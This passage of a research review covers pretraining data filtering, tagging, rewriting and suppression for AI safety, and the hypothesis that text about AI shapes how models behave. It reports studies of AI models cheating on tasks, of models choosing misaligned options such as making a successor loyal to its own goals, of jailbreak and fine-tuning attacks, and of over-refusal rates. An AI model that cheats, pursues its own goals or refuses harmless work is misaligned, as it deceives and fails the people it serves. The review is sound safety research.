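Researchers can look for collateral loss by testing the filtered and unfiltered models on subjects that are progressively less related to the filtered topic. For a biothreat filter, these would be harmless virology, general biology, other sciences such as chemistry and physics, and everyday reasoning. Collateral loss should be largest in the most closely related subject and shrink as the subjects become less related. If the filtered model is equally worse on every subject, the more likely cause is a shorter training run or an unlucky seed.

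In *DETER*, filtering out medical text also made models worse at biology. The filter deleted the fifth of the corpus with the most medical content, and the researchers measured the models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions. For the model with 1.03 billion weights, filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects. At all four model sizes, the increase on biology was between 24 and 35 per cent of the increase on medicine.

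Token filtering in the same study raised the loss by 3.04 on medicine and 1.01 on biology, so the increase for biology was again about a third as large. This does not necessarily contradict Rathi and Radford, whose token filter harmed biology less than their document filter did, because they measured loss on research papers instead of exam answers. But the *DETER* figures suggest that much of the loss on biology exams came from losing knowledge that biology and medicine share, which filtering smaller pieces of text can't preserve.

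When Shilov and colleagues removed only the biology articles from a model's Wikipedia training data, its loss rose on articles about the related subjects of chemistry, medicine and the environment. Its loss fell on the more distant subjects of culture, geography, history and society, because the freed training time went to the remaining articles.

An average over many subjects can hide such a pattern. The invented example below uses a four-option test with 50 equally weighted subjects.

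| Subjects | Number | Unfiltered score | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Other biology | 3 | 60% | 55% |
| Other science | 16 | 50% | 50% |
| Everything else | 30 | 50% | 51% |
| Average | 50 | 50.8% | 50.7% |

The model has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing in virology, but its average score falls by only 0.1 points because virology is one of fifty subjects. A one-point gain in 30 subjects far from virology, which repeated text could easily produce, would more than offset the loss in the average.

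Reporting each subject's score separately solves this problem but adds noise. If virology has 150 questions, the difference between two models that score about 50 per cent has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a real drop of 10 points could be mistaken for chance. Held-out loss on harmless virology papers would be a more sensitive measure.

Researchers also disagree about which subjects count as harmless. Rathi and Radford treat MMLU's virology questions as part of the target domain, and O'Brien and colleagues left them out of their set of harmless biology questions, but *Mark, Don't Erase* includes them in its measure of useful knowledge. The same fall in virology scores could therefore count as success in one study and damage in another. O'Brien and colleagues found small changes in general scores, but those scores do not measure knowledge of the harmless subjects closest to the filtered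 material. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering did the most harm to natural science, the closest subject they tested.

### An early study of toxicity filters

Toxicity filters offer a more direct test of defensive ability, because moderating content requires recognising the kind of text that the filters remove. Longpre and colleagues studied this in 2023 as part of a project that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. They scored documents with the Perspective API, which rates text for profanity, insults and threats, and deleted any that scored above a threshold. The strictest of the five thresholds they tried left 61 per cent of C4.

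Longpre and colleagues found that stricter filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning every model on labelled examples before the recognition tests did not make up for the missing text. They also trained a model on a corpus without the least toxic 8 per cent of the text, and it did best on every recognition test.

Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity, by 0.7 per cent on average when it removed 5 per cent of the text and by 2.7 per cent when it removed 39 per cent. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller amount of text may explain the drop, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Removing the least toxic 8 per cent raised the average score by 1.7 per cent, and a quality filter that removed 9 per cent raised it by 2.5 per cent.

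The evidence on toxic output has its own weakness, because researchers used the Perspective API both to select text for deletion and to score the models' output. If the API fails to detect some kinds of abuse, they could have stayed in the corpus and also been missed in the output.

In another set of runs, Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained a model without each group in turn. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on 27 question sets from several fields. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

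| Source removed | Share of text | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Average of all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Academic papers | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Social media | 1% | +0.1 | +3.5 | +0.4 |

Removing PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, affected performance on biomedical questions nearly five times as much as it affected the average. Removing general web pages hurt biomedical answers almost as much, and it hurt academic answers much more than removing the academic papers did. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages cover so many topics that models can learn much of the same material from them.

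The runs are noisy, though. Removing social media, about 1 per cent of the text, seemed to improve academic answers by 3.5 per cent, which is hard to explain except by chance. Each condition had only one run, so the 5.8 per cent fall on biomedical questions is plausible but uncertain.

The losses in toxicity recognition were modest. Removing books, Common Crawl or OpenWeb (another collection of web pages) caused the largest losses. On the hardest recognition test, the score fell from 84.1 to between 82.4 and 82.6. These sources also contained the most toxic text, and removing them lowered toxic output. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize recognition during pretraining and rely on later methods to curb toxic output.

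### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the team that made WMDP) tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes it easier to stop a model from being toxic later. They trained models with about a billion weights on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, so that these made up 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the text. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and trained on each mixture twice, with different seeds.

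They expected this to work because a model has to represent more features of text than it has dimensions in its internal activity, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They measured the overlap for each feature as follows:

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a vector of length 1. A value of 0 means the feature has its own direction, and a value of 1 means it shares one with another feature. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, suppressing one also disturbs the other. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, rare features were more entangled than the rest, and adding training examples of them reduced their entanglement to the average.

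The language models showed a similar tendency. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head, one of the model's internal components, to recognise toxic text. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained on none. The improvement was more noticeable among the heads with the most accurate classifiers. Those heads matter most for steering, which reduces toxicity by shifting the activity of a few selected heads while the model writes.

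The table shows toxicity (0 to 100) on two sets of prompts and the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column. DPO is a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training text and later treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
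| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With either treatment applied to both models, it was less toxic. Steering also raises general loss, so the fairest comparison is between models whose loss rose by a similar amount. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a lower general loss than the clean model with medium steering. It was also much less toxic on ToxiGen and about equally toxic on the other prompts.

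Steering worked best when about 10 per cent of the pretraining text was toxic, and the benefit shrank above that. Adding toxic text helped much less with ordinary instruction fine-tuning, where toxicity on ToxiGen was 39.3 with clean text and 37.6 with 10 per cent toxic text. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with 200 computer-optimised prompts, which succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the clean one. With so few prompts, that difference could be chance.

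The experiment does not fully isolate toxicity as the cause. Adding 4chan text also increased the total amount of training text, and Mohri and colleagues found that even junk can help a sufficiently large model. ToxiGen's toxic prompts concern 13 demographic groups, and terms for such groups are scarce in C4. The 4chan posts may have helped partly by supplying those terms. Adding an equal number of harmless forum posts about the same groups instead would test this.

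### Facts and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the biothreat experiments, where removing the harmful text worked. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing precise facts, which few documents teach, from broad tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. A model may also need to recognise bad behaviour before it can be trained to avoid it, in which case filtering makes that training harder.

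Rathi and Radford offer a reason why toxicity is harder to recognize. Unfamiliar words probably helped their token-filtered model refuse medical questions, but toxic sentences consist largely of words that also appear in harmless training text.

This hypothesis fits well with the results of Li and colleagues, the losses in recognition that Longpre and colleagues found, and the weak resistance to fine-tuning attacks that O'Brien and colleagues saw in another team's toxicity-filtered model.

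Filtering reduced toxic output in both toxicity studies, as long as nobody steered or trained the model afterwards. It also reduced unsafe pictures in the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, with no systematic loss of image quality. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output for every version of their generator, which eroded the benefit of filtering. That supports the idea that a model can pick up an unsafe tendency from harmless material, but it does not show that filtering backfired. The evidence for backfiring comes mainly from language models that researchers steered or trained after pretraining.

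The line between facts and tendencies is also less clear than the hypothesis implies, because recognising abuse takes factual knowledge. A moderator has to know slurs and coded insults, some of which appear in only a few parts of the web. When Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's internal direction for toxicity, about 11 were toxic for the model trained with 4chan text and 6 for the model trained without it. A toxicity filter may therefore remove precise knowledge about abuse, just as a biothreat filter removes facts about viruses, while leaving some of the tendency to be abusive. This would explain why filtering can make a model worse at spotting abuse without making it reliably polite.

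Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis directly. The biothreat studies mostly measured knowledge in base models, while the strongest toxicity results come from models after steering or DPO, so the studies differ in more than the kind of text filtered. A fair test would remove a factual subject from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, give both models the same post-training, and measure what each model knows, recognises and does. O'Brien and colleagues call their explanation speculation, though it is still plausible. Developers may be able to keep toxic text and tag it, rather than delete it or leave it unmarked.

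### Tests of defensive work

Among defensive tasks, content moderation has the best evidence because the recognition tests by Longpre and colleagues closely resemble it. No published comparison appears to have tested filtered and unfiltered language models on defensive tasks in vaccine research or cybersecurity.

The nearest evidence on vaccines comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. In one of its tests, a model predicts how mutations affect a protein. Such predictions can help vaccine designers anticipate how a virus will change, but could also help someone design a more dangerous one. In models with 3 billion weights, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory results by 0.124 on average for viruses. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

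The loss varied widely between virus families. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV (six laboratory datasets), but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza (nine datasets). A developer worried about engineered influenza would have gained almost nothing from this filter, while HIV researchers would have lost a useful tool.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on general text plus at most one specialist collection, such as papers on cybersecurity, virology or nuclear physics. They then measured how well each model predicted unseen papers. A model trained without the cybersecurity papers predicts such papers less well, but the score covers the whole collection, so it does not show whether the model lost more skill at attack or at defence.

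A better experiment would pair tasks that draw on the same knowledge, such as exploiting a software flaw and repairing it, and compare how much filtering lowers each score. If both scores fall equally, filtering has reduced defensive ability as much as offensive ability. The smallest models in these studies are probably too weak at both tasks to show a loss.

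## Tagging or suppressing flagged text instead of deleting it

Deleting flagged text also removes information that could have helped a vaccine developer or a content moderator. Model developers can instead tag the text, rewrite it, let it train only a removable part of the network, or use it to train the model away from the subject. The table shows what the model still learns in each case and who can access that knowledge later.

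| Treatment of flagged text | What the model still learns | Who can call it up later |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Whatever the filter missed or other text implies | Anyone who fine-tunes the model on the subject or pastes documents into the prompt |
| Tag it | Nearly all of it, together with the label | Anyone who controls the tag |
| Rewrite it | The facts that the rewriter kept, with a warning or refusal attached | Any user, as far as the facts go |
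| Confine it | Nearly all of it, mostly in a removable part of the network | Whoever holds the removable part |
| Train against it | Usually less than after deletion | Anyone who fine-tunes the model for longer |

### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether a model could learn from bad text without imitating it. They split every document into sentences, or into lines if it was computer code, and had a program score each one. Sentences that scored above a threshold got a marker meaning "good" in front of them, and the rest got one meaning "bad". The model then trained on all of it in the usual way:

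loss = −Σ log p(marker and sentence | all earlier markers and sentences)

The model still learned vocabulary, grammar and facts from the bad sentences, but it learned to predict such sentences after the "bad" marker. To get clean text from the finished model, the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker.

Suppose 2 per cent of the sentences in a corpus are toxic. A model that imitates the corpus perfectly writes toxic sentences 2 per cent of the time. If the scorer catches 95 per cent of the toxic sentences, only about 0.1 per cent of the sentences marked "good" are toxic, and the model imitates that rate when it starts from the "good" marker. A filter of the same accuracy would leave the same 0.1 per cent in the corpus, but the tagged model also learns from the sentences the filter would delete.

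Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens, and tried to keep them from producing offensive comments, personal information such as phone numbers, or Python code that breaks the language's style guide. The average toxicity of the models' writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training.

The researchers trained their filtered models without the worst-scoring documents and repeated the rest to make up the missing tokens. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style. But on personal information and code style, it reduced general ability more than any other method. They measured general ability by how far a model's predictions were from those of a much stronger model, GPT-3 for ordinary text and a version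 of Codex for code. After fine-tuning on a set of language tests, the conditionally trained models stayed closest to the ordinary ones. The filtered model did better at writing working programs, and it was the only one to match the ordinary model when given 100 attempts per problem.

The filter removed whole documents while the tags applied to single sentences, so the comparison was not quite like for like. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging sentences worked much better than tagging documents, so some of the advantage over filtering may come from labelling smaller pieces of text. Similarly, removing tokens did less damage than filtering documents in the medical experiments. Korbak and colleagues also used the same classifier to tag the toxic text and to score the results, so any abuse it missed would have been left untagged in training and uncounted in the scores.

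The tags worked better when they were introduced earlier. On personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags from the halfway point, and later introductions did worse still. But the tags were only a partial defence. When another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out bad text, the scores for every method were still climbing after ten rounds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also draw out such text without searching for prompts, by starting the model with the "bad" marker.

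### A recipe with several parts

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined tagging with rewriting in a 1.7-billion-weight model called SafeLM. They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the dangers. For example, a web page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, followed by short moral lessons based on them.

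The tag was a warning token inserted at a random 5 per cent of positions in harmful text. It works differently from Korbak's markers when the model generates text. The software keeps several candidate continuations, uses the model's probability that the warning token comes next as a sign of harm, and drops the half with the highest probability.

All the models then received the same chat training, including practice at refusing. Nearly all of them refused harmful requests afterward, so the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which often makes models refuse less, and tested them again. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

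| Pretraining text | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents (score 0) | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and the guided search | About 8% |

The tags and the search together made the largest difference, about 12 points, followed by the rewritten documents with 10. In Maini and colleagues' own figures, moral education made the smallest difference of the four steps, 5.1 points, although they write that it brought the largest gain. These differences may depend on the order of the steps, since each was tested only on top of the earlier ones. The timing of the tags mattered, as it had for Korbak and colleagues. When the tags appeared only in the chat training, about 30 per cent of attacks succeeded.

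The poor result for deletion in the second row of the table comes from a harsh version of the method. Keeping only documents with a score of 0 removes everything even slightly sensitive, far more than a filter for seriously harmful text would. Some of the improvement from rewriting may also come from training on a great deal of careful, explanatory prose by an assistant that already had safety training, rather than from the harmful material itself. Having Llama rewrite harmless documents the same way would show how much of the benefit came from that prose.

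It is also unclear whether the model got better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more often. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. But in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), SafeLM refused 33.2 per cent of other harmless prompts, about twice as many as the paper's own models did. Applying the paper's post-training to SafeLM's base model reduced this to 17.3 per cent, but more attacks then succeeded. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from SafeLM's original post-training rather than its pretraining text.

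### When to start

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied only when Maini's recipe began. The models had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. The rewritten text, refusals and tagged text were added from the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe documents.

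The best starting point depended on how the model was used. When the model generated text normally, starting at 20 or 60 per cent gave the safest base and chat models, and 20 per cent was best after the mathematics fine-tuning. In the same setting, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. With the guided search, it was generally best to start at the beginning. The search relies on the model predicting the warning token accurately, and more practice probably helps with that. Against computer-optimised jailbreaks, however, models using the search were more robust if the recipe had started at 20 or 60 per cent.

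Starting earlier also meant training on more of the special text, so these results mix timing with quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that the models did not get steadily safer as the quantity grew. That rules out the simplest explanation, that more special text always makes a model safer, but a moderate amount might still work better than a large one regardless of when training introduces it. Packing the same amount of special text into a shorter, later period would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

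Training only on safe text can weaken factual recall. On TriviaQA, which tests recall, the score was 6.0 per cent with safe text only and 12.7 per cent with the recipe from the start. Average accuracy over seven tests differed much less, at 36.1 and 37.2 per cent. The rewritten documents may have preserved facts that the safe text lacked, although they also added a lot of new text.

Minder and colleagues tried a lighter kind of annotation, leaving harmful documents otherwise unchanged but inserting a short comment at a random point. In the comment, an assistant reacts to the preceding text, guided by a written set of values. They did the same for an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about a tenth of all documents, adding 0.55 per cent to the training text. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. The baselines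 were an ordinary model and one that was given the harmful documents but had their tokens excluded from the loss.

Adding the comments from the start was no better than adding them during midtraining for resisting jailbreaks, but it was much better for choosing between conflicting values. On dilemmas that the training never covered, starting early instead of in midtraining lowered the rate of risky choices by about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model also had five times as much training text, so its size may not fully explain the bigger drop. The benefit mostly failed to appear without later chat training in the same style.

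In a smaller experiment in the same study, Minder and colleagues kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them. The model's score on following the written values fell to about that of the ordinary model. It apparently learned much less from the comments when it was not also learning from the text they were about, which is a reason to keep the harmful text. This was a single variation on a 1.7-billion-weight model, so the experiment needs repeating.

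### How well a tag contains bad behaviour

Developers have since applied the idea behind conditional training to later stages of training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) cites Korbak and Maini as forerunners of its method. During fine-tuning, the prompt names an unwanted trait so that the model shows less of it when the prompt is absent. Because the instruction can account for the bad behaviour, the model need not change how it behaves in general.

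O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this with a new token with no earlier meaning. They continued training a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of invented documents, in which AI systems misbehave in a "quarantine" mode and otherwise behave well. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the quarantine token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice on 21 per cent of questions, compared with 49 per cent for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the invented documents. The model trained on those documents still kept harmless habits from the same fine-tuning, such as answering in German.

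However, prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. An ordinary prompt, used during fine-tuning to tell the model to give harmful advice, was better at preventing that advice later. A tag seems able to greatly change how likely bad behaviour is, but these results give little reason to rely on it to prevent that behaviour completely.

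### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues wanted a model that could learn from flagged text and then lose what it had learned. Before training, they set aside a small part of every layer for the target domain. In their test on Wikipedia, this was one attention head in 32 and 64 neurons in 4,096. The training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- With text that the classifier confidently flags, the whole network makes the predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
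- With some of the text that it confidently passes, the reserved part is switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- The remaining text, including anything doubtful, trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The main advantage of this method is how it handles the classifier's mistakes. When a filter misses a target document, the model learns as much from it as it would in an ordinary run. In this method, the reserved weights have already begun to specialise in the subject, so a missed document mostly changes those weights, which the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring which weights unlabelled text affected most, and found that they were mainly the reserved ones.

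They measured the remaining problem as leakage:

leakage = tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / target tokens that the classifier missed

To get the top figure, they trained ordinary models on English children's stories with more and more Spanish text mixed in, and recorded how the loss on Spanish fell. They then trained a 64-million-weight model with their own method, and let a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, go unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model with 965,000 tokens of Spanish:

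leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the tokens it misses train the model normally. The Spanish text totalled about 720 million tokens, so a filter would need a recall of roughly 99.9 per cent to match this method at 80 per cent. Leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million weights, had higher leakage.

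These figures would probably be worse for a harder subject such as biothreats. Biothreat papers share most of their words with ordinary biology, while Spanish differs from English in nearly every word. The figures may also understate leakage, because deleting the reserved weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still has some grasp of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results but not when they measured leakage.

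The Wikipedia test was more realistic. It used a model with 254 million weights and a classifier that made natural mistakes. The researchers compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on the other subjects, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. When retrained on biology, their model and the strictly filtered one both took 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, took 13 million.

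Roland and colleagues developed the idea further and tested it on models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a separate small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching the modules on and off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering would need a run for each version. The method matched filtering when every document was correctly labelled, and did much better when half the labels were missing. They calculated that 60 per cent of an ordinary training run would give the same loss on the removed subjects as their method, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. The 60 per cent figure probably overstates how much knowledge of those subjects survived, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is general skill with scientific English.

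Confinement suits a company that hosts its own models, because it can switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. But anyone who steals the complete model also gets the dangerous module, and a developer who wants to publish the weights must delete that module first. Neither team tested whether the separation survives post-training.

### Training against the subject

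Korbak and colleagues included an early form of active suppression in their comparison. Training raised the probability of the correct next token in good sentences, as usual, but lowered it in bad ones. This method produced the model most resistant to hostile prompts on toxicity, but the least resistant on personal information.

*DETER* applies suppression on top of its filter for medical text. After every 50 ordinary updates on the retained text, the researchers made one update in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the software that turns gradients into weight changes, the two kinds of update are

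ordinary: weights ← weights − η × (gradient of the loss on retained text)

suppression: weights ← weights + 5η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

where η is the learning rate. The first makes retained text easier to predict and the second makes medical text harder to predict. For the largest model they used 3η instead of 5η.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

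| Weights | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression tripled the fine-tuning needed for the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 for the largest. RMU used the same amount of medical text, but only after pretraining, and added little to the fine-tuning needed at any model size. Spreading the suppression through pretraining evidently makes it harder to undo, though the experiments do not show why.

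Adding suppression to the filter did moderate harm to biology performance. In the largest model, loss on biology answers rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone, and loss on general subjects rose by 0.16, compared with 0.03. The harm was worse in the smallest model, where loss on biology answers rose by 1.01, compared with 0.49 for filtering alone.

The optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients, and the method works well only if ordinary training and suppression have separate records. When they shared one, the models had a much higher loss on medical text at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. A high loss before an attack can be a very poor guide to how well a model will resist one. Sharing a record also made the models much worse at biology.

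The study also tests timing more cleanly than Sam and colleagues could, because it kept the number of suppression updates the same. At all three model sizes, starting suppression after 60 per cent of pretraining made the model harder to retrain than starting at the beginning. For the 521-million-weight model, the attacker needed 16 times as much text as for filtering alone with the late start, and 13.5 times as much with the early start. But the late start raised the loss on biology by 1.02, compared with 0.70 for the early start, so starting early may be the better trade-off for larger models.

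These are small barriers in absolute terms. Two million tokens is perhaps 300 research papers, or about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining, and every model in the study eventually caught up. Matching the loss on medical papers is also an easy target, as the comparison with the biothreat exams showed, and on medical exam answers the suppressed model was no better protected than the token-filtered one by the end of the attack. Each model had a single pretraining run, and medicine again stood in for a dangerous subject. Suppression also makes a classifier's false positives more harmful than filtering does, because it may train the model to be worse at what a harmless document contains instead of only withholding the document.

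### Which option suits which goal

None of these studies compares all five options on the same corpus, so choosing between them partly requires reasoning from what each option leaves in the model's weights.

A developer who wants to keep facts secret should not rely on tags, because a model that has learned to write phone numbers only after a "bad" marker still contains them. Rewriting has the same problem, because its purpose is to preserve the information. Deletion is the natural choice for weights that anyone can download, and adding suppression slows relearning, at least at small scale. If the classifier misses a lot, confinement looks better than deletion, provided the developer removes the reserved part of the model before release. Rathi and Radford, whose own method is a form of deletion, call filtering a "blunt instrument" and suggest training a model to organise itself by capability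 instead. They would still want other safeguards at deployment.

For controlling behaviour, the evidence favours keeping the text and labelling or rewriting it. If examples of a broad tendency such as rudeness are deleted, the model could still learn most of the same things from other text. Labelled examples show the model which behaviour to avoid, and the experiments with toxic forum posts suggest that they can also make later correction easier. This is most useful to a company that runs the model itself and so controls the tag and the search, since someone who downloads the weights can drop both.

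Recognising harm is the goal that deletion serves worst. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity and found that harmful and harmless text were easiest to tell apart in the models that had seen tagged examples from the start. Content moderators need to make that distinction. Confinement could also help if the developer kept the complete model in-house to screen requests and answers and gave the public the version without the dangerous part, though nobody in these studies tried this.

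## Removing or adding text about AI systems

When developers turn a base model into a chatbot, they train it to play an AI assistant. By then the model has trained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive their makers. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model learns from such text how AIs are expected to behave and then behaves that way. If so, developers could improve a model's behaviour by removing text about bad AIs or adding text about good ones.

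### Where the idea comes from

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, set out the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) and called for experiments to test it. Tice and colleagues, who ran the main experiment, also credit essays by Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers Janus and nostalgebraist.

To predict the next line of a story during pretraining, a model has to learn what each kind of character tends to do. If a prompt contains "You are an AI assistant", the most probable continuation depends partly on what AIs did in the training text. Factual statements can also influence what a model does. A model trained on articles stating that a certain chatbot always answers in German may answer in German when a prompt gives it that chatbot's name.

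AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an early test in which Anthropic researchers fine-tuned Claude on invented documents. The documents reported either that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks or that it never does. The model trained on reports of cheating cheated more when given a task where cheating was tempting, but any later training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The documents also named the model and came late in its training. Ordinary web text about AI is much less direct, so the result is weak evidence of how that text affects models.

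### A word list and 15 million invented documents

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a paper released in January 2026 and later accepted at the machine learning conference ICML. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on different data. The unfiltered model used the pretraining run from *Deep Ignorance*, and the filtered model trained on a corpus with most of the text about AI removed. The other two trained on the unfiltered corpus plus invented documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

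The filter, a word list, deleted any document containing one of 221 terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also deleted any document that combined one of 128 words for an intelligent machine or other non-human mind with one of 336 mostly negative words, such as "robot" with "kills". The two words could be far apart, so the filter would also have deleted a review of a robot vacuum cleaner that warned of dangerous stairs. It flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of the midtraining data.

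Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 documents about hostile AIs and similar beings in a labelled set of 529, while deleting less than a tenth of the corpus. It probably catches a smaller share of such documents outside that set, because they built it around these examples. The list also removed a lot of harmless text. One deleted document was a podcast transcript that consisted mostly of an advertisement for a networking course but included a guest's remark that humans would be in endless conflict with any equally intelligent species.

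The test for misalignment consists of 4,174 scenarios, written by Claude Opus 4.5, in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

Other language models wrote the invented documents, basing them on the article questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the bad option and about as many in which it takes the good one, usually with its reasons. The documents were news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and there were almost 15 million of them, totaling about 11 billion tokens. The models wrote none for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect carries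 over to new scenarios.

### What the models chose

The table gives the misalignment rate, the percentage of scenarios in which a model chose the bad option. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, with the prompt "You are an AI assistant".

| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
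| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Bad-AI text added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Good-AI text added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

Among the base models, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding good-AI text lowered it by about 35 points on both. Tice and colleagues suggest that the good-AI documents worked better than filtering because many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model had hardly any examples of AIs in such situations. Adding bad-AI text raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and did not change it on the textbook questions.

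Filtering can be combined with good-AI text, but it then adds little. On the article questions, base models trained on good-AI text had a misalignment rate of 4 per cent with the filter and 9 per cent without it. After post-training, the gap was about 2 percentage points.

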